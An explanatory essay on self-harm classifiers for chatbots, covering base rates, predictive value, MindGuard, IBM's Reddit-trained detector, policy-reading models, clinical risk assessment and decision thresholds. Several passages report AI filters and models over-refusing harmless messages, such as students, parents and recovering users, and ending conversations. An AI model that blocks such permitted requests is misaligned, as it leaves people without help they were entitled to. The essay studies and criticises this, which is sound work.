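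Suppose a classifier ranks ten messages from most to least suspicious, and the three true cases come first, second and fifth. When the threshold is just low enough to catch the first case, every flag is correct, and the same holds for the second. Catching the third case means flagging five messages, of which three are true. The shares of correct flags are then 1, 1 and 0.6, and their average, about 0.87, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

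If there were ten times as many harmless messages, ranked in the same pattern, catching the third case would mean flagging 23 messages instead of five. The average would fall to 0.71, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

So the gap between 0.841 and 0.673 could partly reflect how common each kind of content was in the test set. But self-harm/instructions still has the second-lowest score of the 13 labels, and I would be wary of any system that relied on it alone to keep self-harm methods from users.

 

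A score of 0.826 also doesn't mean that 82.6% of flags for self-harm/intent are right. The document doesn't give that share for any threshold.

The tests are also fairly old. OpenAI ran them on datasets available when it released the model on September 26, 2024, using only text samples from public data. Although the company trained the model partly on data from real use, the results don't measure how it performs on current chatbot conversations. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

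### A detector trained on Reddit posts

Good results on a test set can hide a serious problem, as they did with a self-harm detector built at IBM. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained it on Reddit posts. Their examples of self-harm came from SuicideWatch, a forum where people discuss suicidal thoughts, and their examples of everything else came from a general forum for teenagers. They used 40,000 posts and kept a tenth of them for the final test.

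The detector did very well on those held-back posts. Zhang and Ren then tried it on 20,000 entries from IBM's internal logs of prompts and chatbot responses. Five people had labelled these entries.

| Measure | Reddit test posts | Chat logs, original detector | Chat logs, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 98.13% | 30.19% | 82.18% |
| Sensitivity | 96.03% | 35.96% | 93.26% |
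| Share of harmless text flagged | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |

The percentages imply that the logs held 89 true cases. The original detector caught 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms. It flagged a smaller share of harmless text than it had on Reddit, but true cases were so rare in the logs that most of its flags were still wrong. If an application refused every flagged message, about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. Zhang and Ren call guardrails with this problem "almost unusable".

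The first of their two explanations was that text written by a language model differs from text written by people. To test this, they had a model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the detector on the paraphrases. Sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%, but the share of harmless posts flagged barely changed, from 1.77% to 1.87%. Machine-written style might therefore explain some missed cases, but it does little to explain the false refusals. The effect on missed cases is also uncertain, because one of the published paraphrases leaves out much of the original post, including the writer's statement that they feel alone.

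The second explanation, that the training data covered too few subjects, fits the false alarms better. The detector had learned to separate posts on a suicide forum from teenagers' everyday chat. The logs covered a far wider range of subjects, and the training data had no examples of how to classify them.

To reduce false alarms, Zhang and Ren trained the detector on its own mistakes. They ran it over the logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates and checking for variety, they added these to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. The new detector sorted text into three classes, then merged the results into self-harm and everything else. On the logs, it caught 83 of the 89 true cases and raised 18 false alarms instead of 74.

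The logged examples seem to matter more than the third class. Zhang and Ren also trained a two-class version that used the false alarms in place of the teenagers' posts. It caught 85 cases and raised 28 false alarms, still far better than the original.

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. Zhang and Ren kept only log entries on which all five annotators agreed, so the test left out many of the ambiguous messages that are hardest to classify. They also don't say whether the 20,000 test entries excluded the false alarms used for training. On a separate set of chatbot answers, many of them probably about software, the share of flags that were correct rose from 12.66% to only 35.29%.

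The remedy also didn't change what a positive label means. Zhang and Ren define self-harm content much as OpenAI does, as content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, but they labelled every SuicideWatch post in their training data as an example. Many people post there because they want help. A detector trained this way learns to put them in the same class as someone encouraging suicide, regardless of the written definition. *OneShield* (2025) describes IBM's guardrail framework, which includes the detector but uses a separate policy component to determine what happens after it applies a label. Zhang and Ren say the framework can answer users who raise self-harm with supportive information.

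## Classifiers that read intent and context

A label on a single message often can't distinguish someone who stopped self-harming years ago from someone who started again this week. There are at least three ways to give a system more information: a small classifier can read the whole conversation, a larger reasoning model can apply a written policy, or the chatbot can ask the user what they mean.

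| | Conversation classifier | Policy-reading model | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The latest message and everything before it | A written policy and the text to judge | The message and, one turn later, the user's reply |
| Output | A label with a probability behind it | A verdict with the reasoning for it | An answer, a partial answer or a refusal |
| Delay | Short, because the model is small | Longer, because the model reasons before deciding | A full extra turn, which the user may never take |
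| Privacy cost | Software rereads the conversation at each new message | Similar, plus a written opinion about the user | The user has to reveal more to get an answer |

The first two designs give users less privacy if the developer sends conversations to another company for checking. Developers can avoid that by running an openly released model on their own machines.

### How MindGuard learned to read a conversation

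Farinhas and colleagues released MindGuard, a conversation classifier, in February 2026. They worked with psychologists to define three classes for a user's message. "Safe" includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and figures of speech such as "drowning in work". "Self-harm" covers direct or implied suicidal thoughts, questions about methods, and past attempts that the person links to how they feel now. "Harm to others" covers threats against identifiable people and the abuse or neglect of dependants.

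Painful subjects can therefore count as safe. The clinical reason is that treating all distress as danger can damage trust and make people less willing to disclose their distress.

Real crisis messages are rare, so the team trained MindGuard on invented ones. They wrote about 300 scenarios with clinical experts, and for each one a language model played the patient while another played a therapist who couldn't see the script. In one scenario, an isolated person makes small talk for five messages, then wonders whether anyone would notice if they were gone, and first mentions suicide in the eighth. The conversations produced 5,812 user messages, about 38% of them unsafe.

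GLM-4.6, the model that played the patients, also labelled their messages by majority vote over five attempts. It labelled each message with the whole conversation as input, whereas MindGuard's input stops at the message it is classifying. The extra context probably made the labels more accurate, but some may depend on later messages that MindGuard can't use.

MindGuard is a retrained version of Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guardrail. Qwen3Guard already has a middle label, "Controversial", for queries whose intent or context could be misread (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe messages, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 15.0% of safe ones in its stricter mode. Retraining it as MindGuard reduced that to 3.1%.

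Classifiers can be trained on real conversations rather than invented ones, but this reduces users' privacy. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot with a separate guardrail trained on real use.

### What the false positive rates show

For the test, psychologists played patients in chats with one of the company's chatbots. The test set has 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations. Of these messages, 42 (3.7%) were unsafe, 20 involving self-harm and 22 involving harm to others.

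The first column of figures below is the false positive rate at 90% sensitivity. The other columns are based on the models' verdicts without adjusting the threshold.

| Model | Safe messages flagged at 90% sensitivity | Self-harm messages caught (of 20) | Harm-to-others messages caught (of 22) | Safe messages flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 7 | 14 | 11 |
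| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are OpenAI's policy readers, and "B" stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of size. On self-harm, MindGuard 8B and the 120B policy reader each caught 15 of 20 messages, and they wrongly put 13 and 12 safe messages in that class, respectively. MindGuard scores far better than both policy readers in the first column, but all of its advantage in the plain verdicts came from harm to others. For a self-harm filter, this test is better evidence that a small model can match a much larger one than that it is more accurate.

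To compare models at equal sensitivity, Farinhas and colleagues took the probability that each model gave to the word "unsafe" and lowered the threshold until the model caught nine in ten unsafe messages. The 20B model flagged 82.2% of harmless messages only at that lowered threshold. Its plain verdicts flagged 14 of 1,092, or 1.3%, though they also missed 16 of the 42 unsafe messages. A reasoning model has usually reached a verdict before it writes "unsafe", so the probability of that word may be a poor guide to which of its "safe" verdicts were doubtful. The 120B version did much better on the same measure, so the problem isn't common to all policy readers. Still, a developer who wanted to make the 20B model more sensitive couldn't do it by lowering the threshold, and rewriting the policy would make more sense.

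With only 42 unsafe messages, each one changes the measured sensitivity by 2.4 percentage points. If the messages were independent, catching 15 of 20 self-harm messages would be compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%. The uncertainty is larger than that because all 42 messages came from about 17 conversations.

The models also had different instructions. Llama Guard's self-harm category included withdrawal and loss of interest, which would often count as safe under the psychologists' definition. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard emphasized imminent risk, which could have caused it to miss subtler signs.

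All nine authors work for Sword Health, a company that develops mental health chatbots and has an interest in showing that a specialised classifier beats general ones. Its staff also designed the categories, the training data and the test. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it is a reason to want an independent test on conversations with a different chatbot. The company has released the models and the test set so that others can check the result.

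Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the flag changes what a chatbot does. They ran 725 simulated conversations in which a patient gradually revealed a danger. GLM-4.6 carried on with ordinary therapy talk in 25.1% of them without a classifier and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard. GLM-4.6 also graded the results, after playing the patients and labelling the messages in training, so this result is less independent than it looks. The test did not count needless interventions.

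### Models that apply a written policy

A conventional classifier learns its rules from labelled examples. A policy reader takes the rules as input along with the text, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. For example, a drug charity could write a rule that allows questions about dangerous combinations.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar tool that the company uses internally, Safety Reasoner. For self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then reviews that content more carefully. So the system begins with a topic-level check but doesn't have to block anything at that stage. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user reads the reply, which reduces the delay but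 can mean intervening after the user has seen something harmful.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, counting a test item as correct only if the model got every one of its several policies right. This scoring makes the figures look low. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. OpenAI also warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, which is more worrying for self-harm. It says the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, so a moderator shouldn't treat that reasoning as a reliable account of a user's state of mind.

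Some evidence suggests that models don't reliably follow the policy they are given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found them generally unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned. If that holds for drug questions, the charity's carefully written exception might have little effect.

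In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rules that two trainee clinical psychologists had finalised for checking a chatbot's replies. One rule requires a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, when the user is in crisis. The model flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a resource as needing one. When the researchers asked it only whether each of those 55 replies contained a resource, it correctly identified one in 54, which shows that it could detect the resource but didn't apply the rule correctly.

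One alternative is to ask the model only for 16 facts and let ordinary code apply the rules, so that every verdict can be traced to its cause. But the system assigns any uncertain fact its most cautious value, so it treats an unclear conversation as one about self-harm. Its false crisis alarm rate was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% when the model judged directly.

The system was also very sensitive to wording. The team revised the rules and the questions put to the model, then ran the system again on 500 replies to borderline health prompts. Blocked replies rose from 30 to 80. The clinicians' rule changes accounted for a net six of the extra 50, and the reworded questions accounted for the other 44. A written policy may be easy to inspect, but small changes in how a model interprets it can affect what gets blocked more than changes to the policy itself.

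### What a classifier can copy from clinicians

Clinicians who assess suicide risk ask about suicidal thoughts, intent, plans, access to means and past attempts. The short version of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* covers most of these in six questions. The first two are about wishing to be dead and having thoughts of suicide. Anyone who has had such thoughts answers three more, on whether they have considered how they would do it, intend to act, and have worked out the details. Everyone answers the last question, which is about past attempts and preparations.

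*Piloting a Peer Support Program* rates a person's risk as moderate if they have considered how they might attempt suicide, or if their last attempt or preparation was more than three months ago. The risk is high if they intend to act, have a worked-out plan, or have made an attempt or preparations more recently. The person in the third example message, who has thoughts but no plan, would be at low risk if they had no intention to act and no past attempts. MindGuard doesn't have these levels, and puts that person in the same class as someone who has chosen a date.

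A classifier could learn to grade statements by these questions, because people sometimes write about their plans and past attempts, but it can't interview them. When a patient answers no to the question about intention, the clinician learns something, although the answer may be false. When a chatbot user hasn't mentioned intention, a classifier can't tell from the text whether they have none or just haven't brought it up. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, put the share of people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour at roughly 50 to 60%.

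Even clinicians can grade the same text differently. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two raters gave the same severity rating to 59 of 94 messages, although they were within one level of each other on 89.

Predicting what a person will do later is harder still. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, followed 1,818 psychiatric patients from a Boston emergency department. Before each patient left, the clinician rated the chance of a suicide attempt. The researchers scored these ratings by area under the curve, the probability that a patient who later attempted suicide had a higher rating than one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The clinicians scored 0.67 for the following month and 0.60 for six months, while a model that used the patients' own answers to a questionnaire scored 0.76 and 0.77. About four in ten patients didn't complete the one-month survey,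 but the researchers weighted the results to allow for this and checked medical records.

Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that, of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving hospital, clinicians had rated 70% as not at risk. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of prediction software, more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm had been classed as low risk by the algorithms.

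MindGuard's area under the curve, 0.982, can't be compared with the Boston clinicians' much lower figure because the two measure different things. MindGuard predicts how psychologists will label a message. Nobody has checked whether the people who wrote such messages later came to harm, and reading a message is a weak way to predict that.

For this reason, some health services have rejected risk grading altogether. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* calls sorting patients into fixed low, medium and high risk groups "unacceptable", partly because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. A company that built those grades into a chatbot would be copying a practice that NHS England wants its staff to abandon.

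At least two of the three alternatives that Teismann and colleagues present seem more suitable for software. A severity-based assessment describes current thoughts, intentions and plans without forecasting. A needs-based assessment is meant to identify what is driving the crisis and what would help. A classifier can contribute to the first by marking what the user has said. The second requires a conversation, which a chatbot can at least begin.

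### Asking or guessing what the user wants

The simplest way for a model to learn a user's intent is to ask. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a set of "clarify-first" instructions for models. Under the most detailed version, the model should answer clearly safe requests, refuse clearly harmful ones and ask one targeted question when unclear intent could change the right response. But the study found that instructions of this general kind mostly affect how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

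Models also seldom ask for clarification unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can identify an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but otherwise tend to choose one meaning and answer that. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. These findings concern ambiguous questions in general, so they may not fully apply to messages about suicide, which companies train their models to handle carefully.

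The wording of the question matters too. NHS England tells clinicians to avoid leading questions and suggests open ones, such as asking what is on the person's mind about suicide. It also warns them not to take a denial at face value, because shame and fear can keep people from admitting suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that asks "Are you planning to hurt yourself?" and answers only if the user says no gives a suicidal person a reason to lie. It would be better to give the student who wants statistics the figures and ask an open question alongside them.

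A model can also infer the user's intent without asking, and there is evidence that models do. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing only a model's internal representation of the user, from hostile toward benign, reduced refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. A filter that relies on such inferences will sometimes refuse benign users and sometimes help hostile ones, and people can lie about their purpose.

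Developers have tried to train models to judge intent better. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on its safety policies so that they can reason about which policy applies before they answer. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training examples with structured reasoning about context. In models that answer without reasoning first, this training reduced needless refusals with little loss of general ability. Reasoning models trained only on general problems rarely refused harmless questions but handled harmful ones very badly until the researchers added the FalseReject examples to their training. So the ability to reason step by step doesn't by itself give a model good judgement about intent.

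*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that adding one sentence to a short safety prompt raised models' safety scores by more than 10% on average. When given long lists of rules, however, models began to match harmless questions to prohibited categories that didn't apply.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts how a model chooses its words instead of retraining it. A model about to refuse a harmless question usually still has a helpful opening among its candidate words. The method compares the candidates with and without an extremely strict safety prompt and uses the difference to raise or lower the chance of a refusal. Across five test sets, it modestly reduced refusals of harmless questions, by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%.

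### Tests that keep the subject and change the purpose

A test of whether a model responds to intent or only to topic has to keep the topic fixed while varying the intent. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 30 requests on each of ten sensitive topics, including drugs and self-harm. The requests span five levels, from plainly educational to clearly harmful, and the largest group is borderline. Each request also has two rewordings, which brings the total to 900 per model. A topic-level filter would refuse self-harm questions at all five levels, while a good intent-level filter would answer those at the first two levels and refuse those at the last two.

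*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, goes further by keeping the question the same and varying only the motive. One question about vaccines comes either from a medical student or from someone preparing a speech full of false claims. But the contrast is between benign and malicious people, and a suicidal person is neither. A model could do well on these pairs and still respond badly to someone in danger.

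The opposite approach keeps the intent the same and changes the wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests groups of paraphrases, because a small change that preserves the meaning can turn an answer into a refusal. According to the paper, most earlier tests score each prompt separately and so can't detect this. Whether someone seeking help gets an answer may therefore depend on how they happened to phrase the question.

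Models seem to differ in general caution at least as much as in judgement. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more borderline but harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). If some models were much better at reading intent, they would refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, and the correlation would be weaker.

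Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared five models on two popular benchmarks and found that a model can look well balanced on one and refuse far too often on the other, so a single benchmark can't establish how often a model overblocks. Two automated graders agreed almost perfectly on which harmless questions a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on whether it had complied with borderline harmful ones (0.356).

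It is debatable whether a chatbot should answer some of the test questions. Lyu and colleagues took their 500 borderline prompts from Health-ORSC-Bench. Health-ORSC-Bench rewrote harmful requests into milder ones and kept those that at least four of seven guardrail models classified as harmless. Up to three of the seven could therefore have flagged a prompt that the benchmark counts as safe to answer.

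### The six messages with context added

The next table classifies the six example messages using MindGuard's written class definitions, first each on its own and then after an earlier message. The real classifier may classify them differently.

| Message | Alone | What the user wrote earlier | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks for suicide statistics | Safe | They no longer see the point of anything | Could go either way |
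| A person mentions past self-harm that they now manage | Safe | The urges came back this week | Self-harm |
| A person has thoughts of suicide but no plan | Self-harm | The thoughts are passing ones, and they have a therapist and a close family | Possibly safe |
| A parent asks about warning signs in a child | Safe | The child said last night that they want to die | Still safe |
| A person asks for a method | Self-harm | They are writing a crime novel | Still self-harm |
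| A drug user asks which combinations are dangerous | Safe | They want to die | Self-harm |

Context changes how the past self-harm example and the drug question should be classified. In both cases, a classifier that read only the latest message would miss someone in danger.

The third message may change in the other direction. MindGuard's training data treated passive thoughts of suicide as safe when the person had strong reasons for living. A therapist might agree that no emergency action is needed, but would be unlikely to change the subject. "Safe" here means only that the message doesn't call for a crisis response, and a developer who took it to mean nothing was wrong would let the person down.

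In the parent's case, the child could be in immediate danger, but MindGuard's classes cover only users who might harm themselves or someone else. The policy that Farinhas and colleagues wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard explicitly lists worry about another person's safety as safe. Both systems would rightly let the parent's message through, but neither would signal that the parent needs an urgent reply.

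Even if the system correctly judges that a user is writing a novel, it can help with the scene but still has a reason to withhold instructions that would be dangerous to another reader.

MindGuard classifies the drug question differently only if the earlier statement is in the same conversation. If the user wrote it yesterday in another chat, it would not be part of MindGuard's input. A system that used earlier chats would catch more cases like this, but it would have to keep a record of who has said they want to die.

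## False alarms, missed cases and where to set the threshold

Every filter described so far will sometimes flag a harmless message or miss a dangerous one. Developers can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. But they can't choose how often their users send dangerous messages, and that can affect how reliable a flag is more than the filter's accuracy does.

### From sensitivity to predictive value

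Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, and 2% of them (200) come from people in crisis. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 180 of the 200. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 5% of the other 9,800 messages, or 490. Of its 670 flags, 180 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 27%.

The same steps work for any filter:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

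This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives this form for medical screening.

The calculation is quicker with odds. In the example, a crisis message is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% against 5%). A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a crisis by 18, from 1:49 to 18:49, which gives the same 27% probability as before. The multiplier depends on the filter, and the starting odds depend on who uses the product. Halving the false alarm rate would double the multiplier to 36, but raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 20.

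### Three filters on 1,800 invented messages

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter from the health company Verily with OpenAI's moderation service and an NVIDIA guardrail. Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages. Half described crises, including suicide, self-harm, substance misuse, psychosis and abuse, and half were ordinary health messages. The last column of the table below gives projected results for a setting where 2% of messages are crises.

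| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises missed (of 900) | False alarms (of 900) | Predictive value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 9 | 7 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 523 | 1 | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 217 | 220 | 6% |

About 76% of the NVIDIA guardrail's flags on the test set were correct, because half the messages were crises. If 2% of messages were crises, the guardrail would produce 152 correct flags and about 2,400 false alarms per 10,000 messages.

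OpenAI's service has the best predictive value in the table but would miss 116 of the 200 crises in those 10,000 messages. A filter can always look precise by flagging very little. Its 90% predictive value also depends on a single false alarm, and Nelson and colleagues give a 95% interval of 72% to 99%. Its sensitivity is low partly because OpenAI's labels don't cover every kind of crisis in the test, and it ranged from 0.097 to 0.916 depending on the kind.

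Verily reports very good results, but on an easy test. The harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance bills and picking up medication. None resembled the student's question about suicide statistics or the parent's question about warning signs, the kinds of messages that filters tend to overblock. Among the crisis messages, 91% stated the danger explicitly. The two clinicians who labelled the set scored 0.99 for agreement beyond chance, compared with 0.57 for MindGuard's more realistic test conversations.

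Nelson and colleagues also tested the filters on 794 messages related to mental health from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. If 2% of messages were crises, about 12% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 15% for OpenAI's service and 14% for NVIDIA's guardrail. Most of the differences in predictive value therefore disappear when the harmless messages are closer to the subject. NVIDIA had trained its guardrail on some of these messages, which may have raised its score.

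Verily's filter also sorts the crises it finds by type. It assigned at least one wrong category to 88 of the 898 messages it flagged, which could matter if an application uses the category to choose a helpline.

Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and hold shares in it, including both clinicians who labelled the 1,800 messages. The authors acknowledge that using invented single messages is a limitation. They conclude that where crises are rare, even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight.

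### At a general chatbot's base rate

The base rate of crises on a general chatbot is probably much lower than 2%. At 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit suicidal planning or intent among weekly users, the predictive value of Verily's filter falls to about 16% even at its original specificity, or more than five false alarms for every correct flag. At the lower specificity, the predictive value is about 1%.

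OpenAI's 0.15% counts users over a week, while Verily's filter judges single messages, so 16% is probably too high for identifying users. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless messages at random, a person who sent 50 of them in a week would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors would cluster on people who often discuss sad subjects, so fewer users would be affected, but those users would be flagged repeatedly.

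OpenAI's other estimate, 0.05% of messages, uses the right unit and gives a predictive value of about 6%. Neither estimate covers all the kinds of crisis in Verily's test, and including them all would raise the base rate. OpenAI also warns that both estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

A developer worried about missed cases can lower the threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that content it should have blocked usually got through because the classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was tuning its thresholds.

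Research on predicting suicide from health records shows that raising the threshold can leave many cases undetected. In one study cited in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. Limiting an intervention to that group would have used staff very efficiently but missed more than half of the deaths.

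### A rule for acting on a flag

Whether a predictive value of 16% is good enough depends on what the system does next. Pauker and Kassirer introduced medicine's standard way to work this out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease compares the expected results of treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algebra.

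For a filter, let p be the probability that the writer is at risk. Let B be the benefit of the response to a person at risk, compared with getting the ordinary answer. Let H be the cost of the same response to a person who isn't at risk. The system should respond when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). Only the ratio of benefit to cost matters, so the units can be anything.

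The next table uses invented values to illustrate the rule. Nobody seems to have measured the real values for chatbots, although users' accounts of being refused give some idea of H.

| Response | Benefit if at risk (B) | Cost if not (H) | Respond when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual and add a helpline number | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Set the question aside and ask how the person is | 100 | 25 | 20% |
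| End the conversation and offer nothing | 0 | 25 | No value |

A helpline notice takes a student or novelist a second to read, so adding one can be worthwhile even if 99 in 100 people who see it don't need it. Anthropic's helpline banner is an example.

The last row has no threshold because p × 0 can't exceed a positive cost, however accurate the detection. If the shut-off leaves a suicidal person worse off, B is negative, and the response does the most harm when the filter correctly flags someone. Ryan McBain, a health economist at Harvard who has tested chatbots on questions about suicide, made a similar point in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025). He thought a chatbot should respond to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with sympathy and a hotline number, not an error code or a statement that it can't discuss the subject.

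Ending the conversation keeps dangerous instructions from a person who might use them, so a defender of shut-offs could argue that B is greater than zero. But the system can get the same benefit by withholding the instructions and continuing to talk. Ending the conversation would need some further benefit to justify the help people lose when it stops.

The choice of response can also change which filter is best. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus the number of false alarms weighted by H/B. The next table applies it to Verily's comparison, per 10,000 messages at a 2% base rate. One point equals the benefit of responding to one person in crisis.

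| Filter | B is 100 times H | B equals H | H is four times B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 197 | 120 | −116 |
| OpenAI | 84 | 74 | 45 |
| NVIDIA | 128 | −2,239 | −9,413 |
| No filter, respond to every message | 102 | −9,600 | −39,000 |

When a false alarm does very little harm, the NVIDIA guardrail scores better than OpenAI's service despite raising thousands of them. Showing the helpline with every message also scores better, because OpenAI's service misses over half the crises. When a false alarm does as much harm as a correct flag does good, the NVIDIA guardrail is far worse than doing nothing. These scores use the easy test set, so the first two columns overstate how well Verily's filter performs.

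The ratio of harms can also be worked out from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company that ends conversations at a given threshold has made a similar judgement about its users, whether or not anyone there has worked out the ratio.

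### Where clinicians disagree about false alarms

The argument over false alarms long predates chatbots. In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the patients predicted to be at high risk of suicide were false positives, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, write that all later prospective studies had similar results. They conclude that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for interventions to reduce suicide, and that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

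Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that a low predictive value isn't a reason to reject a tool if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. They cite an economic study of US primary care that estimated how accurate a prediction would have to be to justify its cost. At a specificity of 95%, safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the minimum was 1.7%. Fazel helped develop one of the prediction tools they defend, but the economic study supports their general point. That study can't be used to set a threshold for chatbots, because it concerned future attempts and interventions by health staff.

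The two positions differ less when the response imposes little burden. When the threshold is below the base rate, the decision rule is to respond to everyone, as Nielssen and colleagues want. A helpline link that is always on the screen would do this without a classifier. A filter becomes useful for responses that are too burdensome or intrusive to give everyone, and false alarms matter most for those responses.

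Seyedsalehi and Fazel also stress calibration, which means that a tool's stated probabilities match what actually happens. The decision rule depends on calibration because p is the probability for a particular message, and a classifier's raw score may not be a probability. Suppose nine in ten messages that score 0.9 are crises on a test set where half of all messages are. If that score is equally strong evidence of a crisis elsewhere, the true probability is about 16% where 2% of messages are crises, and under 0.5% where 0.05% are. A developer who read the 0.9 as a 90% chance of danger in either setting would respond far too drastically.

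Predictive value can't replace p either, because it averages over all flags. If 16% of a filter's flags are right, the share is presumably lower among messages that only just crossed the threshold.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Real conversations give a better idea of what a classifier misses than invented messages do. *Beyond Simulations*, by Stamatis and colleagues, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, the mental health chatbot, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash has two separate safeguards. The chatbot is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, and a classifier reads the user's messages and can bring up a banner. The classifier has a broad first check and a slower, more exacting second one.

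To look for missed cases, the researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In September, a single positive verdict flagged a conversation. The judge flagged 576 conversations, 300 of which the classifier had already caught. Psychologists reviewed the other 276 and confirmed risk in 45, or 16%. That was too much reviewing to sustain, so in December the researchers required three positive verdicts out of four. The judge then flagged 224 conversations, 156 of which the classifier had caught. The psychologists confirmed risk in 35 of the other 68, or 51%.

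In total, the classifier missed 80 conversations with confirmed risk, but the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When later messages used only the code, the classifier didn't flag them, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help.

The three remaining conversations all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, an ambiguous abbreviation came up at the end. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, and the user wrote in feedback that the urge had gone. The audit counts the third conversation as a failure because it measures whether resources appeared, not whether the person got help.

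The classifier's 80 misses are a lot compared with the 456 conversations it caught. Even if all 456 were true cases, it would have found only 85% of the risky conversations that the judge flagged. The true figure may be lower, because nobody reviewed those 456 and December's stricter rule probably hid some misses. Because the 456 weren't reviewed, the audit also doesn't show how often the deployed classifier raises false alarms.

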